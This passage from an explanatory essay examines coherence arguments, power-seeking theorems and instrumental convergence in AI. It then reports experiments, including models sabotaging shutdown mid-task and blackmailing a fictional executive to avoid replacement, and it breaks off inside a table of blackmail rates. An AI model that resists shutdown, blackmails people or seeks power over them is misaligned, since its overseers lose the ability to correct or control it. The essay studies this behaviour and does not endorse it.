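This shows that gaps in an agent's preferences can make it miss opportunities, but a missed opportunity is not a sure loss. Whether a real system would fill these gaps depends on whether its training includes such opportunities and rewards taking them. Engineers might even want the gaps. For example, Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference about when people shut them down.

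### Whether training removes the losses

In a 2023 paper, the philosopher Adam Bales examined the argument that advanced AI will behave like a utility maximizer because it would otherwise be open to exploitation. He concluded that the simple version of this argument fails, though he thought its failure was informative about how to model such systems. One problem is that a weakness does no harm until someone exploits it. The purchasing agent loses money only if a broker makes the right offers in the right order, and fixing every such weakness would take computation or training that might be more useful elsewhere. A capable AI should avoid the losses it is likely to meet, but the theorem requires consistency across every possible choice.

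Current language models still give inconsistent probabilities, which matters because an agent that must judge the odds for itself needs consistent probabilities as well as consistent preferences. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. In one especially bad case, the answers were 40.00% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise and 81.67% for one or the other. At those odds, a trader could buy a bet that pays $1 on a small fall and another on a small rise for 78.33 cents in total, then sell a bet that pays $1 on either outcome for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps 3.34 cents.

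The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2% of the money staked, against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to about 20%, against Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. But models with more consistent answers also tended to make more accurate forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, as we would expect if training for accuracy also removes inconsistency. Andrews cites more direct evidence from Chandak and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a model to forecast events. Its answers became harder to exploit, although it wasn't trained for consistency.

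There is less evidence for Omohundro's own mechanism, in which an AI finds and repairs its inconsistencies. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a test in which the experimenter asks a language model to choose between pairs of resources, finds any cycles in its answers, and then asks whether it wants to change its preferences to remove them. A model that usually said yes would show, at least in words, the tendency Omohundro predicted.

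Even an AI that tries to make its preferences consistent may not succeed. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a machine that ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. It notices a conflict over oranges and pears and decides to rank them equally. The cycle remains, because apples still rank above bananas and pears still rank above apples. Grace guesses that such unhelpful repairs are rarer than helpful ones. She argues more broadly that any pressure toward consistency has finite strength, so researchers need to measure how fast it works and how much consistency a disaster would require.

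### A description that fits anything

Even if the coherence argument's premises were true, its conclusion would not rule out any behavior. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. Knowing only that an AI will behave like a utility maximizer, we therefore can't conclude anything about whether it will try to survive or acquire resources.

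The same reasoning can make the money pump's victim look rational. Perhaps the purchasing agent enjoys changing suppliers and thinks $10 is a fair price for it. People call its payments a loss because they assume it wants money and supplies. The coherence argument has definite implications only if there is a restriction on what the agent values, such as that it cares how the world turns out and not which movements it makes along the way.

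A defender can reasonably answer that people will build agents of this kind, because an agent is useful to an owner who knows what result they want but not how to get it. But the owner usually cares about the method too. A sales assistant that won't lie to a customer can satisfy all four axioms, provided its options specify how it makes the sale as well as whether it does. It is then a utility maximizer that doesn't pursue sales by every available means.

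Grace suggests the term pseudo-agents for machines that push toward particular goals without being utility maximizers. Exact maximization takes more computation than any physical system could perform, so every real agent, humans included, is at best a pseudo-agent. The range runs from systems like a thermostat to one that would renovate the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Grace imagines a housekeeping robot made from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might tidy reliably without looking for new ways to get the house tidy, and nothing in its design would lead it to become more consistent.

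Customer demand could push developers toward maximization or away from it. Customers want systems that take over planning as well as labor, which favors something closer to maximization. But if near-maximizers cause expensive surprises, customers will want less maximization, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Pseudo-agents aren't necessarily safe, though. Grace thinks humans may not be very far along the range toward maximization, but resemble maximizers closely enough to be alarming.

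### What reward does to a neural network

Deep learning also means that an AI's utility function can't simply be read off its reward function, the most obvious place to look. In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the researcher Alex Turner argued against the natural assumption that a system trained by reinforcement learning wants whatever its reward function measures.

During training, the reward guides changes to the strengths of the network's connections, but it doesn't become part of the network. After training, engineers can delete the program that computes the reward, and the system will behave as before.

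The cleaning robot earns reward for a low reading on a dust sensor. Training might give it a habit of heading for dusty corners, a goal of making the floor clean, or a goal of getting a low reading by any means, including covering the sensor. Any of these could have produced the same rewards in training. Turner's argument shows that engineers can't infer a system's goal from its reward function, but it doesn't rule out that some systems will come to seek reward.

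Neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning gives a network the explicit utility function that Omohundro thought critical. If a language model's choices are consistent enough that it acts as though it had one, that consistency must have developed during training, and researchers have to look for it in the model's behavior.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

The evidence that attracted the most attention came from *Utility Engineering* (2025), a Center for AI Safety paper. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models many pairs of these events, each pair in both orders, asked which event the model would prefer, and fitted a utility function to the answers.

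The larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. Random answers would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers about three events form a cycle. Larger models also gave gambles utilities closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as the theorem requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

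This is evidence of consistent rankings in systems that nobody designed to have a utility function. It is weaker evidence for the coherence argument, in which consistency comes from removing losses, because nobody had been running money pumps on these models. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had similar preferences, which they suspect comes from overlapping training text. A model could give consistent answers just because it has learned what people generally think about parrots, money and war.

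Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the rankings stay consistent when the options change slightly. They rewrote 100 of the statements in seven versions each, from least to most desirable, and compared each version with 30 unrelated statements. If a model prefers an event to an alternative, it should not switch to the alternative when the event gets better. On average, across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences were free of such reversals. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on had the best result, 80.1%.

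A gap of the kind Thornley describes would not explain the reversals, because an agent with a gap can stay undecided as one option improves, but the improvement gives it no reason to start preferring the other. When the models compared two versions directly, they also chose the better one about 97% of the time. Some models therefore prefer a better version to a worse one, the worse one to an unrelated statement, and the unrelated statement to the better version. A money pump needs a cycle of this kind.

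However, the test is strict, because a single small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. If the seven results were in random order without ties, only one sequence in 5,040 would pass. Most of the sequences did rise overall. The models clearly have preferences, but those preferences don't fit on a single exact scale.

Ajayi and colleagues didn't find that consistency grows with size. With reasoning off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Consistency was lowest on religion and personal freedom, which human writers disagree about, and highest on saving lives and species. This again suggests much of the consistency comes from human text.

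Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found similarly mixed results when they had twelve models choose between investments. The models' rankings were transitive or nearly so, and every model disliked risk. But moving an option within the list, or adding a third investment that was plainly worse, could change the value a model attached to that option. These effects mattered mostly when a model was close to indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues had averaged over both orders, which is sensible for measuring a ranking but hides the effect of order, which the other side may control in a real negotiation.

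An agent's utility function should also affect what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the original finding with seven newer models, whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

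Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference. The models could have done better, since entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent answers about preferences are not evidence of motives. They didn't test the most advanced models, and a model might discount a sponsor's promise that it has no reason to believe. But the result is strong evidence against treating a fitted utility function as the cause of a model's behavior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also recommends using such tests to diagnose a trained system, not as proof of a stable utility function.

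### Errors in long reasoning

Most of these experiments involve short answers, whereas the classic arguments are about agents that carry out long plans. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how models fail as tasks get longer. They gave models the same problem at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, and mostly variance if its answers scatter. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. A machine that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have low error-incoherence.

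Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, or inconsistency between attempts. In larger Qwen3 models, this share was lower on easy questions but level or higher on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, they learned the correct goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

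The measurements don't support a prediction that broad. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post by the blogger RobertM, points out that a system that almost never errs would still score as very incoherent if its few errors were random, even though it could pursue a harmful goal very successfully. A rock is perfectly coherent by the same measure. A reply on the researchers' behalf accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications for alignment.

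The finding that models' answers are more scattered after longer reasoning may also reflect the questions rather than the models. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one can. This could explain why the difference remained when Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

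One commenter on RobertM's post replied more generally that AI companies are deliberately training for consistency over time. An agent that works on software for hours has to remember its purpose, notice its mistakes and avoid undoing finished work. Random errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them, as Hägele and colleagues themselves say, so any system that succeeds at long tasks must have learned to correct them. This is a better mechanism than the money pump because inconsistency causes losses throughout training, without a clever broker to exploit it.

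It does not lead all the way to a single utility function. Another commenter observed that Google is far more capable than it was with ten employees, but that its parts probably fit together less well. An AI could likewise become excellent at each of a thousand tasks without the tasks serving any common purpose. Training on long tasks penalizes wasted effort within a task, but it does little to stop an agent's aims in one task from conflicting with its aims in another, unless the training also includes work that combines them.

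### What remains of the claim

Neural networks don't come with an explicit utility function, so that assumption has been dropped. The conclusion that capable AI must behave like a utility maximizer never depended on it, because the theorem is only about what an agent chooses. Physicists could likewise drop Fresnel's elastic ether and keep his formulas.

The argument is harder to repair without the assumption that an AI will rewrite itself until it is consistent. As with Carnot's engine, the old conclusion needs a new premise. The best candidate is that long tasks put pressure on an AI to be consistent, and the forecasting experiments show that training for success can reduce inconsistency even when consistency isn't the target. But this pressure would remove only the inconsistencies that hurt performance in training. The prediction that a capable AI will rank everything on one scale therefore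 doesn't follow for systems built this way, and current models don't behave as if they had such a scale.

A weaker claim does follow. Systems trained to finish long tasks will seldom defeat their own purposes within those tasks, and they will keep working toward a result when circumstances change in ways their training prepared them for. This claim can be tested, unlike the claim that an AI will maximize some utility function. It would be false if models completed longer and longer tasks but still undid their own work, or paid twice for the same thing, as often as before. Such a system may have no overall goal, but it can still competently pursue a harmful goal for as long as a task lasts.

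## Why almost any goal favors survival, resources and power

The claim that survival, resources and power help with nearly every goal might outlast the idea of AI as a utility maximizer, because staying on can help an agent reach its goal even if it doesn't rank every outcome on one scale. Russell's coffee robot, for example, can't fetch coffee once it is off. Philosophers and computer scientists have proved several versions of this claim, but all of them are much weaker than the version that worries people.

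### Three claims in one definition

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom went straight from what would help most agents to what many of them will do. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims and adds a stronger one, which an argument for catastrophe needs:

- Usefulness: survival, resources and power would help an agent achieve most goals.
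- Pursuit: many intelligent agents will try to get them.
- Catastrophic pursuit: many will go so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Survival isn't useful for every goal. An agent that wants to be destroyed has no use for it, and an agent may not need to survive if someone else will carry out its goal. According to a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom thought keeping one's goals mattered more than staying alive, because the need for survival depends so much on the goal.

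Whether a step is useful also depends on what it is compared with. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Buying a fleet of vans would make the delivery more likely than doing nothing, but slower than going straight to the store. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

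To predict whether an agent will pursue something useful, we also have to know what the pursuit would require and how likely it is to succeed. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and would probably fail. People often say that an AI "will have an incentive" to gain resources. This could mean that having resources would help the AI or that trying to get them is worth it, and we can predict its behavior only from the second meaning.

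People often reply that the downsides would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the downsides small is assuming something about what the agent wants. This answer is only partly convincing, because a more capable agent is less likely to fail, whatever it wants, and the risk of failure is a large part of what deters people.

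The claim that an AI would pursue its goals to the point of catastrophe needs a further premise about how much else it cares about. Thorstad likes being paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI with slightly wrong goals might be similar. If it cared a little too much about people drinking green tea, it would be misaligned but not dangerous. Thorstad says the error would be serious enough if the AI saw far too little wrong with disempowering people, or if it valued some achievable goal so much that nothing else could outweigh it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to countries, which seek power but don't usually obliterate their rivals, perhaps because they give some weight to the people living in those rival countries.

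### Counting the goals that favor staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove that agents will pursue power. It examines what an agent would do if we knew its surroundings but not its goal.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good, or stay on and then settle permanently in either the kitchen or the garden. It ranks these three end states without ties and always goes to its favorite. Each state comes first in two of the six possible rankings, so staying on is best for four of them, or two thirds. In those four, the robot stays on because it can't reach the kitchen or the garden any other way, even if it doesn't value being on. With nine places to settle instead of two, staying on would be best for 90% of the rankings.

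Turner and colleagues work with reward functions, which give each state a number. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average, across many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. If every reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. Being on, with the kitchen and the garden both available, has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

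The general theorem replaces the six rankings with all the ways of reassigning a given set of rewards to different states. Suppose two options lead to separate parts of the environment, and the futures open after the first include a copy of those open after the second, with the states relabeled. Then at least as many reassignments favor the first option, which leaves more futures open, as favor the second. Turner and colleagues also prove that agents maximizing their average reward over unlimited time tend not to end up in any one particular state if they could settle in others. Since an agent can't leave shutdown, they conclude that these agents tend to avoid it.

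This result assumes a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and rewards that depend on states and not on how the agent reached them. It also assumes that the agent behaves optimally, which even superhuman trained systems rarely do. One set of futures must contain an exact copy of another, which irregular chance events can prevent. "Most" counts every reassignment equally, although engineers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues discuss most of these limits and expect their main conclusions to hold more widely. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

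### Agents that don't maximize

For trained neural networks, the most doubtful assumption is that the agent behaves optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops that assumption. In its example, Pac-Man can either run into a ghost and die, or escape and reach a cherry or an apple. This choice has the same structure as the robot's.

Suppose the robot's three end states are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximizer goes to the state with the highest value and a minimizer to the one with the lowest. A satisficer accepts any state worth at least 3 and picks among those at random.

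| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switches off | Stays on | Even chance |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switches off | Stays on | Even chance |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stays on | Stays on | Even chance |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stays on | Stays on | Even chance |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stays on | Switches off | Stays on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stays on | Switches off | Stays on |

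The maximizer and the minimizer each stay on in four cases out of six, or two thirds. The satisficer is certain to stay on in two cases and has an even chance in the other four, so its average chance of staying on is also two thirds. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for agents that usually but not always choose the better outcome, and for quantilizers, which pick at random from the best few percent of their options. Researchers had proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximizers.

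These agents are retargetable, meaning that changing their settings can change the result they bring about. Whenever the maximizer's values lead it to switch off, swapping the values of "off" and "kitchen" sends it to the kitchen, and swapping "off" and "garden" sends it to the garden. So for every setting that leads to shutdown, two others keep the agent on. If there are n such swaps and they all give different settings, at least n times as many settings keep the agent on as shut it down. Turner and Tadepalli contrast this with a "stubborn" agent that makes the same choice whatever its settings, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

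The tendency to stay on therefore requires a process whose end result changes with its settings, but not a utility maximizer. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better training methods have more of this flexibility. They discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which early learning algorithms never got out of the first room. No choice of reward could train those algorithms to explore the rest of the temple, whereas a better algorithm can learn to go wherever the reward is. Customers want the same flexibility from a general-purpose AI, which has to do whatever task they give it.

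But a system can be flexible about tasks without being flexible about shutdown. A language model might write a poem or plan a journey depending on its instructions, and still accept being switched off during either task because its developers trained it to. It would be a stubborn agent only about shutdown. Whether the theorem applies to it would then depend on how reliably developers can fix its response to shutdown while leaving the rest of its behavior adjustable.

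The result also depends on what the settings control. The player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves. Suppose only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If we vary how much the agent values different final results, it climbs down under most settings, because a living player can reach many more of those results. If we instead vary how much it values each first move for its own sake, it chooses a fatal move under four fifths of the settings. Counting settings therefore supports survival only for agents that care about outcomes. For the same reason, the usual arguments did not apply to Rohin Shah's twitching robot, which valued only its own movements.

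### When options can be compared by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney looked for a proof that didn't rely on the details of reinforcement learning. The paper is partly a reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024).

Tarsney's agent faces a series of choices and chance events that end in one of several outcomes. Each plan it could follow gives each outcome a probability, and this set of probabilities is called a lottery. The more lotteries an agent can bring about, the more power it has. Its utility function is random in the sense that no outcome is favored in advance, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

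Such an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers every lottery that the second does and at least one more. If the first position extends the available lotteries in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent will choose it with probability 1. The agent may even give something up or take a risk to get there.

Survival usually fits this description, with some idealization. A destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, so it faces a single lottery over outcomes. A surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options. Free information also fits, because an agent that learns something can always act as if it hadn't.

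Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option includes everything the other offers. Tarsney shows that the same tendency can still hold if one option's set of lotteries contains a relabeled copy of the other's. But some pairs of options can't be ranked by any measure of power that also predicts which one a random agent is likelier to choose.

Which of two options gives an agent more power can depend on how many of the possible outcomes would satisfy it. Suppose there are three outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other two equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 60% and leaves the others at 20% each. An agent that would be satisfied with any outcome but one prefers the veto, which gives it a 100% chance of being satisfied, to the boost, which gives it 80%. An agent that would be satisfied with only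 one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 60% chance instead of 50%.

An agent with near-absolute power could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, so we can predict that such power would be useful to an agent without knowing much about its goal. An agent that could gain such power may still not try, depending on the risk and on what it stands to lose. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 0.99 to an agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If the agent expects 0.9 from leaving things as they are, it should try only if its chance of success is above about 91%. If it expects 0.1, a chance of just over 10% is enough. Tarsney concludes that convergence may be of little use for predicting what AIs will do in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it is risky.

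Unlike Turner and Tadepalli, Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, though he is skeptical of the coherence arguments that AIs will do so. He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AIs will be random. An agent might be averse to seeking power, for instance. If we knew nothing about its preferences, we would have to consider a fondness for power equally likely, so the tendency to seek power would remain on balance. But developers can train for the aversion, so they don't have to treat the two as equally likely.

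### Gallow's weaker results

Gallow also starts with random desires but finds much less convergence. One reason is that he allows an agent to care about how it reaches an outcome. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might rather keep calculating than stop to seize the world's computers.

Gallow proves that in a one-time choice between two options, random desires are as likely to favor one as the other. With three or more options, they are slightly more likely to favor those with predictable results. The value of an option with an uncertain result is an average over many outcomes, so it is less often the best or worst available than an option with a certain result. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances of choosing the three options are 38%, 33% and 29%.

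When an agent makes several choices in sequence, Gallow finds two more biases, toward keeping its present desires and toward having more choices later. He finds no bias toward survival, resources or self-improvement as such. The bias toward having more choices can also conflict with the bias toward a predictable future. An agent that survives will usually have more choices later, but a powerful new agent could make the future less predictable by surviving than by shutting down. An AI that improves its own mind will also find it harder to predict what it will do next.

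A defender of convergence can object that one-time choices are a poor test, because survival and resources are useful for what an agent can do with them afterward. The robot example supports this. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to the kitchen or the garden, so that it no longer chooses between them. With values of 10, 5 and 0, staying on is then worth the average of the two rooms. Switching off is better in two of the six cases, worse in two and equally good in two. So the whole advantage of staying on came from being able to choose a room later.

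Gallow's bias toward later choices is therefore much the same effect that Turner and colleagues found. Gallow and Turner's group disagree mainly about how often survival or resources would give an agent choices that matter to it. That depends on the agent's situation and goals, since a robot with nothing left to do, for example, gains nothing from staying on.

Even the bias toward keeping one's goals, which Gallow accepts, is open to dispute. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. This argument is persuasive for an agent that simply changes its mind, but less so for one that expects someone else to change its goal, since stopping that person would serve the goal it has now.

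### From random goals to trained ones

Thorstad thinks the power-seeking theorems don't prove that AIs would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The theorem about shutdown shows at most that an agent will tend to resist being switched off. That would make an AI that was already trying to take over harder to stop, but it isn't a reason to expect an AI to try. Turner and colleagues' definition of power doesn't help much either, because it is so broad that an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to save them.

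Defenders can answer that people control the off switch, so an agent that ensures it stays on takes some power away from them. Tarsney gives a case where one agent's power doesn't reduce the others' power. Friends ordering pizza are all so eager to please that they will accept any toppings one of them suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it. This links an agent's survival to some loss of human control, though not necessarily a large one. An AI could keep itself running by hiding a copy on another computer and leave people's lives otherwise unchanged. Gallow adds that disempowering people might even reduce an AI's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

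In one of his objections, Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of states in which the robot counts sheep forever and can never affect the outside world. If Dreamland has five states, it contains the robot's favorite in five of every seven rankings, so by the same reasoning most robots should want to go there. Engineers could then make AI safe by adding enough sheep-counting states. Anyone who finds this absurd probably thinks a sensible robot would see little difference between one kind of sheep-counting and another. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, and the original argument for avoiding shutdown relied on it.

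The best response is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in something an AI is likely to have goals about. People give AIs tasks that concern buildings, medicines and money, and these can turn out in more ways if the AI keeps working than if it stops. This response seems right, but it makes the argument depend on an assumption about which goals AIs will have. The argument was attractive because it worked without anyone knowing those goals.

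Thorstad's remaining objection extends Ben Garfinkel's point about airplane windows, that most possible arrangements are unlikely. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but one he was never likely to have. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of reassigning the numbers favor a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one.

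In an online discussion of the theorems, Jannes Elstner agreed that Turner's results describe what happens when someone selects from a range of agents, and don't show that any particular trained agent will probably seek power. Elstner thought later work by the researcher Victoria Krakovna came closer to showing this. Turner and Tadepalli present retargetability as a property of the training process, and developers do train AIs for many different purposes, so the range of settings is real, even if the settings aren't equally likely.

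A defender can also argue that if most goals favor seeking power and nobody can verify what goal a system has learned, we shouldn't be confident that its goal is an exception. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it depends on training being unreliable, which none of the theorems address, and Tarsney is unsure whether reliable training will be difficult. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, went well beyond the proofs by predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

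### How each claim does on the three tests

The claim that survival and resources are useful doesn't require a utility maximizer, only an agent with a goal that its later actions can affect. It also holds in systems quite unlike Omohundro's. Turner and colleagues point out that avoiding death in Atari games helps both an agent trying to finish the game and one rewarded for curiosity. The claim can be tested as long as it refers to a definite set of goals. For the tasks people give an AI, for example, it would be false if switching the AI off halfway made no difference to most of them.

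The claim that agents will pursue survival, resources and power doesn't need a maximizer either, but like Carnot's result it needs a new premise. For a trained system, the premise is that the results it works toward vary with its task, and that its training hasn't fixed how it responds to shutdown or to chances to gain resources. Only experiments can show whether current models meet these conditions and behave as predicted. Unlike the theorem about random agents, which doesn't describe any real machine, the claim about trained systems could be proved wrong. The prediction would fail if developers got much better at directing AIs toward distant results and did nothing to discourage resistance to shutdown, yet such resistance became no more common.

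Even for a perfect utility maximizer, these theorems imply a catastrophic pursuit of power only if near-absolute power is within reach, the agent expects much less without it, and it gives little weight to what people would lose. It would be unsafe to wait for the full behavior, but researchers could measure how much harm to others a system will accept for a given gain in control. If the claim is right, systems will accept more harm as the control on offer grows, unless they care enough about the people affected. Researchers would need a separate test of how much a system cares, because otherwise a defender could explain every refusal by saying that the system must have cared enough, and the claim could not be tested.

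## Whether language models pursue instrumental goals

Language models are a good test of instrumental convergence because they are so unlike the machines Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. If these models still protect themselves or deceive people to finish their tasks, the claim holds well beyond the paradigm it came from. Since 2025, researchers have seen models sabotage a shutdown, blackmail a fictional executive and hide what they had done, mostly in staged situations, but they disagree about why the models did it.

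### What would confirm the claim

Suppose a language model is checking a company's accounts overnight when a technician starts to shut down the computer. If the model blocks the shutdown because the accounts aren't finished, it is doing what the claim predicts. The same model should allow the shutdown once the accounts are done. It should also behave similarly when its task is to plan a conference or translate a contract, since the claim is about goals in general. And the behavior shouldn't have a simpler explanation in the prompt or the text the model learned from.

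Four explanations compete, and they differ about what would make the behavior rarer:

| Explanation | Why the model resists or deceives | What should make this rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Means-end reasoning | It works out that doing so helps with its task | Letting it finish first, or replacing it with a system that has the same goal |
| Imitation | The situation resembles stories and records in its training text | Different stories in the training text |
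| Ambiguous instructions | It can't tell which of two instructions comes first | Stating which one has priority |
| Suspicion of a test | It treats the situation as a puzzle or a fiction | Good evidence that the people involved are real |

More than one of these can be true. For instance, a model might learn about blackmail from crime novels and then use it because it would help with the task.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

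Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, ran the best-known shutdown experiments in 2025. A model had to solve a series of math problems and submit its answers. Partway through, it received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. Some models, most notably OpenAI's o3, interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

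For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the company's interpretability team rebuilt the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times:

| What the model knew | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until the warning | 7% |
| It should allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown had priority over everything else | 100% |
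| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| The shutdown came only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% overstates the resistance, because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit the answers early. In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs. In a small replication for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions, compared with the 23.4% Palisade had reported. It never resisted in 100 runs with DeepMind's instructions.

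The DeepMind team concluded that the models had probably resisted because they were unsure which instruction took priority. The team didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but thought the experiment was too sensitive to wording to measure one. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but didn't end it. When DeepMind tested Palisade's wording, it was less effective than DeepMind's own.

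One commenter on the post objected that the models had still worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing. In the commenter's view, this is the reasoning that worries people, and a clear instruction merely outweighed it. The commenter also doubted that developers could write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut. A member of the team replied that the models were reasoning only about their current task, which is different from a general tendency, acquired in training, to stay on whenever possible.

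The commenter is right that Bostrom's thesis never required a survival instinct. A model that resists shutdown during its task and accepts it afterward fits the thesis very well. Imitation of fiction explains this pattern less well, because fictional robots that fight for their lives don't usually stop when their work is done. But submitting the answers also removes the conflict between instructions, so the experiment can't separate means-end reasoning from ambiguity. Both may have played a part, since means-end reasoning could give a model a reason to resist and ambiguous instructions could make resistance seem allowed.

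Suspicion of a test is also hard to rule out. In the runs where Gemini did not comply immediately, its output included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge 33% of the time, and 89% of the time when the instructions had mentioned a possible shutdown.

### Blackmail and leaked documents

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies by having each one manage email for a fictional company. The model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way to stop the replacement. In one version, the model had the goal of serving American interests, which neither the executive nor the new system shared. In another, it had no assigned goal, and according to the emails the new system had the same priorities but worked better.

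| Model | Blackmail when its goal was also at stake | Blackmail when only replacement was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

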